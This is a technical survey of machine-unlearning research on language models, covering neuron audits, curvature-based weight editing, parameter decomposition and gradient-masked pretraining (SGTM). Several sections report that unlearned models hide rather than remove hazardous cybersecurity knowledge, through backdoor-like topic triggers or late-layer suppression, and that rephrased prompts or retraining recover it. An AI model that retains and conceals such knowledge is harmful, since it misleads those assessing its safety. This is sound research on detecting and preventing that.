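The Jacobian here is a matrix that records how much each component of a later state changes when an intermediate state changes slightly. The J-lens averages these matrices over many positions in many texts and uses the average to translate a vector inside the model into the words that the vector makes more likely. The readings are imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) point out in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average.

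Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers.

That result covers only what a neuron contributes at once, not what it contributes across different questions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron passes the test because it contributes a single concept each time, but a developer who deleted it to remove cybersecurity knowledge would also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible.

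A layer with three neurons, for "John", "software" and "scripture", shows what this means for an edit. The question about the tool produces the activations (1, 1, 0), and the question about the Gospel produces (1, 0, 1). These lists are the facts' keys, in the sense that ROME and AlphaEdit use, and the cosine between them is 0.5. So two facts can be entangled even when each neuron has one clear meaning, and the overlapping keys that Hu and colleagues measured don't rule out such neurons. Deleting the "software" neuron instead would spare the Gospel but damage what the model knows about other programs.

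Facts are also usually spread across many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before a model got the fact wrong, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 460,000 neurons in each model, and most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact. When Shone and Dunlap changed the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

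That is encouraging in one respect, because the model lost the author but evidently kept the idea of a famous Latin American writer. However, the number of neurons that must change to break a fact is only a lower limit on the number that help store it, because a model can fail to produce an answer long before every trace of it is gone. And if the neurons represent related concepts, many of them must also help store other facts.

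### The number of neurons grows with the model

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted under the name inneratom-ai (2026), covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured the share of its neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no router and run every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, however, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold:

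| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share has a precedent in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which studied seven smaller models and found that representations became sparser on average as models grew. It also found that early layers combined neurons in superposition, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to higher-level features. Editing single neurons might therefore work better in the middle layers than in the early ones.

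The counts in the table are consistent with the much smaller numbers that Shone and Dunlap found for single facts. Keeping the loss steady requires preserving everything the model does at a token, including its grammar, while breaking a fact only requires making one answer wrong.

The count determines how many neurons somebody has to examine to explain what the model is doing. The share matters more for collisions, where retained tokens need the same neurons as a target token. Suppose, for simplicity, that every token needs a random selection of neurons. With a share of 37.9%, any ten retained tokens would together need about 99% of the neurons that serve a target token. With a share of 21.5%, they would need about 91%, so even the larger model would have few neurons to spare. Real neurons are selective, so unrelated subjects should collide less often than this crude assumption implies. But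 an editor needs to know how many of the neurons that serve the target are idle on retained text, and neither Goodfire's measurement nor the reply's provides that number.

The reply raises a further doubt about Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues left its shared expert, a block that runs on every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included that block, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the figure to 12%. Expert neurons also look more selective than they would if every token reached them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, sorted the same tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This check has not yet been run on Goodfire's model.

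Selectivity that comes from a router is still useful for editing a model's weights, because deleting a neuron in one expert can't affect a token that the router never sends to that expert.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, an ICML 2026 paper, lists several tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has one, such as whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, or plays a single causal role. The same unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, has a short description and a single effect, but its inputs have little in common. None of the tests measures whether deleting the unit would leave other knowledge intact.

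The choice of text matters too, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. An audit on ordinary web text could easily miss a rare second mode like the Colorado neuron's tornado mode. Hazardous knowledge is also rare in ordinary text, so an audit meant to guide its removal would need to include hazardous texts and the harmless texts most similar to them.

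### What unlearning did to 23 models

Neurons may be more useful for finding out what an unlearning method has done. Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examines published models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP. It concludes that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

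WMDP's cybersecurity part has 1,987 questions, which models usually answer by picking a letter from A to D. Some of the unlearned models did little better than guessing in this format. Shone and Dunlap also tested the models without the letters, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

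A model with no knowledge of the subject should answer about a quarter of the questions correctly. Clues in the wording could raise that figure somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain why 14 models answered most of the questions correctly. The other nine may have lost the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form that the second test also fails to detect.

The finding agrees with the relearning experiments, which recovered most of the accuracy that several unlearning methods had removed. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) adds purely behavioural evidence that changed questions and strategic prompts can draw out supposedly forgotten facts. They did so in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

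Comparing individual neurons before and after unlearning showed two main ways of hiding an answer. Shone and Dunlap liken the first to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular kind of input triggers it. Here, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way.

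This should not be very surprising, because a trigger can satisfy both the forget and retain terms of RMU, for example, without removing any facts. Such a trigger works much like clamping autoencoder features when a detector fires, except that training has built the detector into the weights. It responds to the subject of a text rather than to its danger, which may be why CUT, whose checkpoints were among those examined, lowered scores so much on harmless questions about computer security.

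In the second mechanism, the correct answer seems to form partway through the network, and the last layers then suppress it. This appeared in models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to resist later tampering). The suppression came from greatly strengthening a group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text. These neurons are not specific to the knowledge being removed, which helps to explain why gradient ascent so often damages unrelated abilities.

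Both mechanisms add interference and leave the stored facts largely intact. This may be because facts are spread over many neurons. Removing thousands of facts would mean altering many neurons that other knowledge also uses, which the retain term penalises. An optimiser whose objective depends only on outputs can lower the score more easily with one disturbance that covers the whole subject.

The same post reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Fine-tuning also reused neurons that had acquired their roles during pretraining, so even newly taught knowledge may have no neurons of its own for a developer to delete.

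### Unlearning in a network with readable weights

In a large model, researchers have to infer from probabilities and interventions whether a fact is still stored. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* uses networks so small that anyone can look. Each has two layers and learns to evaluate a logical formula such as

(x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀) or (x₉ and x₃ and x₀ and x₇) or …

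Each bracket, called a clause, represents one fact. The trained network has "positive" neurons, which have visibly large weights on a clause's inputs and push the answer towards yes. Its "negative" neurons push the answer towards no when some inputs are on but no clause is complete. One positive neuron can serve several clauses.

The researchers erased a clause in three ways: by gradient ascent, by task arithmetic, and by distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first from examples that leave out the target. They tuned the first two methods so that the network never recognised the target clause but still recognised the others. Then they trained the networks further and counted how many recovered the clause within 60 passes through the data. The results for clauses with no inputs in common were:

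| Method | Change in positive neurons | Change in negative neurons | Recovered after training on other clauses | Recovered after training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 46% | 100% |
| Task arithmetic | 0.004 | 0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 0% | 0% |

The changes are cosine distances between the weights before and after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Gradient ascent and task arithmetic eliminated recognition of the clause but left its encoding almost unchanged. Training on the other clauses often restored the erased one, even though the clauses shared no inputs and so did not overlap in subject matter.

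Random drift in the weights can't easily explain this. During recovery from task arithmetic, at least 97% of the movement in the erased clause's weights was along the line of the original erasure, compared with an average of about 42% for random movement in a clause with four inputs. The proportion was nearly as high for clauses that had not been erased, which suggests that further training restores the network's whole original encoding, including the target.

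Distillation was the only method that prevented recovery of the removed clause, even when the training data included it. Its second network built a new encoding for the remaining clauses, and the researchers suggest that this left no easy place for the missing one. Two networks trained from different starting points would probably show distances near 1 anyway, so the failure to recover the clause is better evidence of removal than the distance is. The drawback is that building a second network is closer to retraining than to editing.

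### Neurons that only mask the target

In the small networks, slight changes spread over the weights hid a clause. *Erase or Hide?* (ICLR, 2026) describes a more concentrated form of hiding in language models. Suppose that three neurons contribute +5, +3 and −1 to the score of a correct answer, for a total of 7. An unlearning method can bring the total to zero by weakening the two neurons that support the answer, or by leaving them unchanged and strengthening the third to −8. The output is the same, but in the second case the first two neurons still support the answer, and any later training that weakens the third will raise the answer's score again.

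The paper calls such neurons "spurious unlearning neurons" and finds that widely used unlearning methods create them. Its own method, Ssiuu, estimates how much each neuron supports or suppresses the target answer and penalises any growth in suppression, so that training has to weaken the support instead. The paper tested Ssiuu against an attacker who retrains the model on private data, and against somebody who trains it on ordinary instruction-following examples without trying to recover anything. Ssiuu withstood both kinds of retraining better than strong rival methods did.

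This account fits the second mechanism in Shone and Dunlap's audit, where the last layers suppress an answer that has already formed. The small networks fit the account only loosely. Their negative neurons changed more than their positive ones, but both changes were very small, and recovery changed both kinds by similar amounts.

Ssiuu's penalty may also miss the backdoor-like mechanism. If a disturbance early in the network stops the supporting neurons from firing on forget texts, their contributions fall to zero without any new negative influence, and this would look like erasure in an attribution score. Where the penalty does work, it moves the edit onto neurons that support the answer, possibly including the neuron for "John" in Llama, and these may also support other answers.

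## Splitting weight matrices by loss curvature

Besides describing a model's activity in terms of neurons or autoencoder features, a developer can split the weight matrices directly, sorting the parts of each matrix by how widely the model uses them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to separate text that a model has memorised word for word from its more general abilities.

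*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, reports that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a prompt of a few words. Goodfire's method doesn't use a forget set. It removes the rarely used parts of a matrix whatever they contain, so the side effects show which other abilities depend on those parts.

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

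The curvature of the loss along a direction measures how steeply the model's error rises as the weights move in that direction from their trained values. Earlier studies measured curvature for individual examples and found that it was high for memorised ones. If a model has memorised a passage, a small change to the right weights stops it from reproducing the passage accurately, and the error rises sharply.

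Averaging over many texts reverses this pattern. In a set of 10,000 passages, a direction used for grammar might have a curvature of 2 on every passage, so its average is also 2. A second direction, used for one memorised passage, might have a curvature of 500 on that passage and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.05. The second direction is much sharper than the first on the memorised passage, but 40 times flatter on average.

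Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for memorised text in the directions with the lowest average curvature. Rare but useful knowledge should also be in those directions, because the average reflects how many texts depend on a direction, not what the direction contributes to them.

### How K-FAC ranks the directions

For a matrix with a million weights, the loss has a trillion second derivatives, so computing the full curvature is impractical. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), originally developed to train networks faster, approximates it using two much smaller matrices.

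Let a be the activation that enters the matrix W at some token, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output there. If W changes by ε u vᵀ, where u and v have length 1, the loss at that token changes by about

ε (u · g)(v · a)

The average square of this change, divided by ε², is the Fisher information along that direction, which serves as the measure of curvature. K-FAC approximates it by averaging the two factors separately:

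curvature(u, v) ≈ average of (u · g)² × average of (v · a)²

The edit then has four steps.

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and record A, the average of a aᵀ, and G, the average of g gᵀ. The gradients come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so this step needs no labels.
2. Find the perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) v_j of A and u_i of G, with their eigenvalues μ_j and λ_i.
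3. Rewrite the matrix as W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.
4. Assign each pair the curvature λ_i μ_j. Keep pairs from the highest curvature downwards until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set C_ij to zero for the others.

AlphaEdit's matrix K₀K₀ᵀ is A in another scale. K-FAC adds G, which records how much the layer's outputs matter to the loss.

Suppose λ = (4, 1) and μ = (9, 1). The four pairs have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first accounts for 72% of the total, so a 60% threshold keeps only that pair. If C₁₁ = 2, C₂₂ = 5 and the other coefficients are zero, the edit keeps the 2 and deletes the 5. A simpler method, truncating the singular value decomposition (SVD) of W, would keep the 5 and delete the 2, because it keeps the largest parts of the matrix regardless of the data.

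Because K-FAC averages g and a separately, it underestimates how much the model relies on that pair if both are large at the same few tokens, as may happen on a memorised passage. But Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of much smaller networks and still found a separation, so the approximation probably doesn't cause it.

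### How much less the model recites

The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. In its feed-forward layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly. After searching over layers and thresholds, Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

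They collected 1,000 training passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens, and used half for tuning and half for testing. A second test used 512 famous quotations whose last eight tokens the model reproduced. The main baseline was BalancedSubnet (BSN), which uses the tuning passages as a forget set and learns which individual weights to switch off.

| Method | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
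|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

Perplexity measures error, so lower is better. Plain SVD did about as well as K-FAC, which suggests that curvature added little on this model. On the 1-billion-weight version, K-FAC left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD and 57.0% for BSN, although BSN had the lowest perplexity.

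Testing on the quotations favours an indiscriminate method. BSN destroyed 40% of them and K-FAC destroyed 84%, but the quotations were not in BSN's forget set, so a developer who wanted to remove only the passages in that set would count their loss as collateral damage.

The rise in perplexity is also large, corresponding to a loss about 6% higher, compared with the 0.1% limit for CIR on another model. Some memorised text survives the edit, including the preamble to the US Constitution, which the edited model still continued word for word. This may be because so many documents quote the preamble that the weight directions used to recite it are no longer rare.

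Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories, and they expect further training to bring some back. Changing the prompt's position alone lengthened the average exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

The results were cleaner for an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. After the edit, the model gave the memorised label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD suppressed the random labels equally well but recovered fewer true ones. The memorised labels in this experiment were errors, so the model lost nothing useful when they were removed.

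### Arithmetic and facts

Language models keep useful things in their flat directions. Merullo and colleagues report the share of its original score that OLMo-2 7B kept on each kind of task:

| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
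| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On PopQA, which tests facts from memory, the score fell from 80.7% to 59.8%. On TriviaQA it fell from 78.0% to 64.8%, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included a relevant article. BSN did much less harm on GSM8K (61.0%) and PopQA (77.9%).

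Rare facts suffered most. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value. (The ranking by frequency is approximate, since it comes from a related model.)

The method therefore separates knowledge by how widely the model uses it, not by subject. It is likely to treat an obscure fact about a pathogen and an obscure fact about a drug the same way, so the edit is poorly suited to removing hazardous biology while keeping medicine. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the health score fell from 34.5% to 30.1%, while the computer science score stayed at 26%.

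Arithmetic is harder to classify, because sums are common in text. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model has memorised many of them or whether each calculation needs precise directions that little else uses.

The evidence that reasoning improved is also weaker than it appears. The score on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but in the paper's worked example, the edited model reaches the right answer through two mistakes. It groups the expression in the wrong order and evaluates "False or not True" as true.

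Goodfire calls the method heavy-handed and suggests restoring desirable abilities through further training. That training resembles a relearning test, so it might bring back the memorised passages along with the arithmetic.

### Layers, data and weak features

Bernstein and colleagues added 500 images of random noise to the training set of a small image classifier. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so directions of highest curvature preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they restored directions, so no threshold could separate the two.

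The data used to measure curvature also mattered. In a classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, curvature computed from correctly labelled images separated them from the wrongly labelled ones in a late layer. When the curvature data included wrongly labelled images, the separation was weaker in that layer and broke down when the researchers combined all layers. So the method works best for someone who can already identify the memorised examples and leave them out.

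A simple linear model helps to explain why useful knowledge goes out with the noise. It has r informative features and d noise features of variance 1 that merely tell the n training examples apart. An informative feature stands out from the noise only if its variance exceeds

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5, so a useful feature with a variance of 1.2 mixes with the noise, and an edit that discards the noise also discards part of the feature. More data lowers the threshold, but never below 1. When few labels are wrong, the model predicts best without any edit.

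Bernstein and colleagues say this kind of edit is not unlearning, because it can't delete chosen items. They also tried removing directions computed from a single image. Removing the top nine directions for one noise image lowered accuracy across all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so even random images share weights.

### Curvature with a chosen target

In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) use K-FAC the other way round. They measure curvature on texts that represent the abilities to keep, then write new facts into the flat directions. On models including Llama-3-8B, general abilities fell by less than 1% on average. They also prove that AlphaEdit's exact null space lies inside the one that curvature defines. A change that leaves a layer's output the same can't affect the loss, but some changes that alter the output don't affect the loss either. The approximate null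 space that AlphaEdit uses in practice is much looser. The losses in arithmetic point to a risk in this approach, since a direction can look flat only because the reference texts rarely use it.

*AI Engram* (2026) proposes a formula for removal. For each concept i, it takes the covariance matrix Σ_i of the concept's activations and subtracts from W the part

W_i = W Σ_i (Σ₁ + … + Σ_n)⁻¹

with a pseudo-inverse if the sum has no inverse. In the two-key example, where t = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8) each stand for one concept, subtracting the target's part sets the output for t to zero and leaves the output for r unchanged. It is the same edit that AlphaEdit's projection gave. If (0, 1) is a third concept, the plane is too crowded. The subtraction removes only 82% of the target's output, and it shifts the outputs for the other two keys by 30% and 24% of that output.

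### Parameter decomposition

K-FAC ranks directions by how much the model uses them, and one direction can still serve several purposes. Parameter decomposition tries to learn parts that each do one job. Current versions write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

with more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns if necessary, much as a sparse autoencoder has more features than an activation has dimensions. Training looks for pieces such that each text needs only a few, and such that removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged.

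The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It handled only toy networks, and Apollo Research reports that it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute it needed by using rank-one pieces and random ablations, but the models it decomposed were only slightly larger. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers.

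Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed a four-layer language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). The model has 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. The models in most unlearning experiments are at least ten times as large, and often a hundred times. In announcing the paper, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about.

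The researchers mention erasing knowledge of biology only as a hypothetical use. In their edit, they changed one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method. The decomposition is also fragile. A 320-step search found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

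*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) comes closest to unlearning. Its version of the method decomposes only the mechanisms that chosen target texts use and leaves everything else in one component. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding weights, which had learned to complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The method found 248 pieces. Deleting those specific to one completion eliminated it and left the model's behaviour on other text almost identical. When they ran the decomposition on only the two prompts, with no general text, deleting the resulting pieces badly damaged the model's behaviour on other text.

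Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that two short memorised strings are an easy target. In a broader test, they searched the four-layer model for every piece involved in CSS, the language that styles web pages. They found 1,638, but many were also active on other text, so they could not delete them all. Removing individual pieces specific to CSS made the model worse at CSS and barely affected its performance on other programming languages.

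The choice of target texts affects how finely the method can separate mechanisms, because two that always act together in those texts may merge into one piece. Duplicate mechanisms are a more serious problem for removal. Training rewards using as few pieces as possible, so if a model has two mechanisms for the same job, the method may find one and leave the other in the catch-all component. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw no sign of this for the two completions but found some preliminary evidence of it for CSS, so deleting the CSS pieces they found could leave a working copy behind.

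## Confining knowledge to removable weights during pretraining: SGTM and GRAM

The methods covered so far search a trained model for the weights, features or directions that encode the target knowledge. A developer who has not yet trained the model can instead use gradient masking, which lets chosen training examples update only chosen weights. If texts about virology can change only a small designated part of the network, deleting that part after training (excision) should remove much of the model's knowledge of virology and leave its other knowledge intact.

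The obvious alternative is to filter virology out of the training data. However, the model still learns from any virology text that the filter misses, and a developer who also wants a version with virology knowledge, perhaps for a vetted laboratory, has to train a second model. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) mainly addresses the missed text, and Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) mainly addresses the need to train a separate model for each version.

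### Gradient routing

Both methods descend from a technique that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change to reduce the error. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and multiplies the gradients at chosen points of the backward pass by numbers that depend on the training example. For a layer with output h and a mask m of zeros and ones, the layer passes on

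m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the gradient. The sum equals h whatever the mask is, so the prediction doesn't change. Only the components where m is 1 send an error signal back to the weights behind them.

In an early test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the word "California" to a single component of its internal state. Afterwards, that component was also closely aligned with the model's output vectors for "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida", although the researchers had routed none of these words.

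To remove knowledge, they added neurons to some layers of a small model and trained it from scratch on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about 20% of the data. For chosen words in these stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that most of the learning happened in the added neurons. Then they deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

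When every forget story was labeled, filtering resisted relearning best, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU once Cloud and colleagues had corrected for its general damage. When some labels were missing, gradient routing caused more forgetting than filtering did, both before and after relearning. But it also did worse on the retained stories, and the harm grew as Cloud and colleagues routed more text.

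A test on a model with 0.7 billion weights separated the knowledge less cleanly. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the model's error more on ordinary web text, which they wanted the model to keep handling well, than on biology texts (1.94 versus 1.69). After they repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to make it relearn biology from two texts, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The gap barely changed when they excluded the 20 routed words, which means that the deleted neurons had been used for more of biology than those words.

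### How SGTM divides the weights and the data

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) presents SGTM as an improved form of gradient routing. Before training, the developer designates a few attention heads and a few feed-forward neurons in every transformer block for the target knowledge. A neuron's weights are its row of the layer's first matrix and its column of the second. A head's weights are those that compute its queries, keys and values, plus its share of the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. All other weights, usually including the token embeddings, are retained weights.

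A classifier then sorts the training texts. Texts that it confidently assigns to the target subject form one category, texts that it confidently assigns elsewhere form a second, and the rest stay unlabelled. SGTM treats each category differently:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled target | Whole model | Gradients of retained weights set to zero | Designated only |
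| Labelled retained | Designated weights set to zero | Normal | Retained only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Normal | Both |

After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero for good.

Switching off the designated weights during training on texts labelled as retained prepares the model for their removal, because the remaining weights have to make good predictions without them. The research agenda *selective modularity a research agenda* warns that this step needs care when labels are imperfect. If a target text is mislabelled as retained, the model learns its contents directly in the weights that will be kept. Leaving doubtful texts unlabelled is safer, because the designated weights can then absorb some of their contents.

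SGTM also masks gradients at a different point from the 2024 method. Let a be the hidden activations that enter a feed-forward layer's second matrix, W₂, and g the gradient at its output. As in CIR, the gradient for W₂ is g aᵀ. The error signal sent back to the first matrix, W₁, and to earlier layers is W₂ᵀg. Cloud and colleagues masked this error signal. Their mask therefore protected the retained rows of W₁ but let target texts change the retained columns of W₂. It also cut the error signal to earlier layers, which distorted the updates to the designated weights there. SGTM computes every gradient normally and then discards those of the retained weights in all layers. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two on Wikipedia, the older version ended training at roughly the level that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

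### Why missed texts tend to update the designated weights

The names of other states also became associated with the component for the word "California", although they were not routed there. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their explanation, routing some target texts creates features in the designated weights that are useful for the whole subject. Those features then help the model predict related texts that nobody labelled. The prediction error on those texts is therefore already small, which leaves little for the other weights to learn.

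For example, suppose a model has to output 1 for some fact, and its output is the sum of contributions from a designated neuron and a retained neuron, both starting at zero. Four in five texts that state the fact are labelled. Labelled texts increase only the designated contribution, while unlabelled texts increase both equally. Every increase is proportional to the remaining error, so by the time the error reaches zero, the designated contribution has grown five times as much as the retained one. Removing the designated neuron then leaves a sixth of the answer, or 17%. If the labelled texts were filtered out instead, the model would train only on the unlabelled fifth, and with enough repetition its ordinary weights would learn the whole answer.

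The effect is larger if the designated neuron fires more strongly on such texts, because the update to a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation. If it fires three times as strongly as the retained neuron, its contribution grows nine times as fast on each text, and removing it leaves only about 2% of the answer.

Shilov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They turned off all the masks and measured how large an update each test text would cause, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish texts produced much larger updates to the designated weights than English texts did, as expected if absorption occurs. However, the retained weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. The model had already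 been divided by training with perfect labels, so these measurements don't show how well such a division forms when labels are missing.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The bilingual experiment let Shilov and colleagues control how many target texts went unlabelled. They trained a model with 64 million weights on about 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and their Spanish translations. They designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each block for Spanish. Since Spanish text uses many tokens that English text doesn't, they let training on both languages update the embeddings.

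Removing the weights can make a model's error misleadingly high, because it may push the probabilities of some words far too low, which is trivial to correct. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted one adjustable number per token, using text in both languages, before measuring most of the errors they report.

Whenever the labels missed any Spanish text, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did. When they missed 1%, it removed nearly as much as a perfect filter. The finished model was somewhat worse at English, about as good as the filtered model was after 80% of its training. Shilov and colleagues also simulated classifiers with many combinations of errors. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did in most of them, except where the classifier found all the Spanish text, and its advantage was largest where the classifier found 40% to 80% of it.

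They then measured how much the surviving weights learned from the missed texts, and call this quantity leakage:

leakage = (target tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled target tokens in training)

The denominator was the 144 million tokens of Spanish text, 20% of the total, that they left unlabelled. To get the numerator, they trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found that about 965,000 Spanish tokens produced the same error on Spanish as the excised model had. The leakage was therefore about 0.7%. With filtering it would be 100% by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns in the ordinary way from any texts the filter missed.

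For this model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million weights. If the trend continued, masking would become safer as models grew, but even the largest model in the comparison was tiny by current standards.

The leakage figures may also be too low. Shilov and colleagues did not correct for misleadingly high errors here, to keep the comparison across sizes simple, and any such errors would make the excised model seem worse at Spanish than it is. The missed stories were a random sample, so they resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, which may have less in common with the features in the designated weights.

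### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

The second experiment used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, including any errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles again made up 3.7% of the tokens. They designated one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block. All articles classified as biology counted as labelled target texts. A random 10% of the other articles counted as labelled retained texts, and the rest stayed unlabelled.

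SGTM was compared with two data filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain a good deal of biology. All models trained for the same number of steps.

Differences in error are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted each one into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could match the result with 38% less computing power than the unfiltered model used. A high penalty is desirable for biology and undesirable for everything else:

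| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models were trained on other articles during the freed steps. The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

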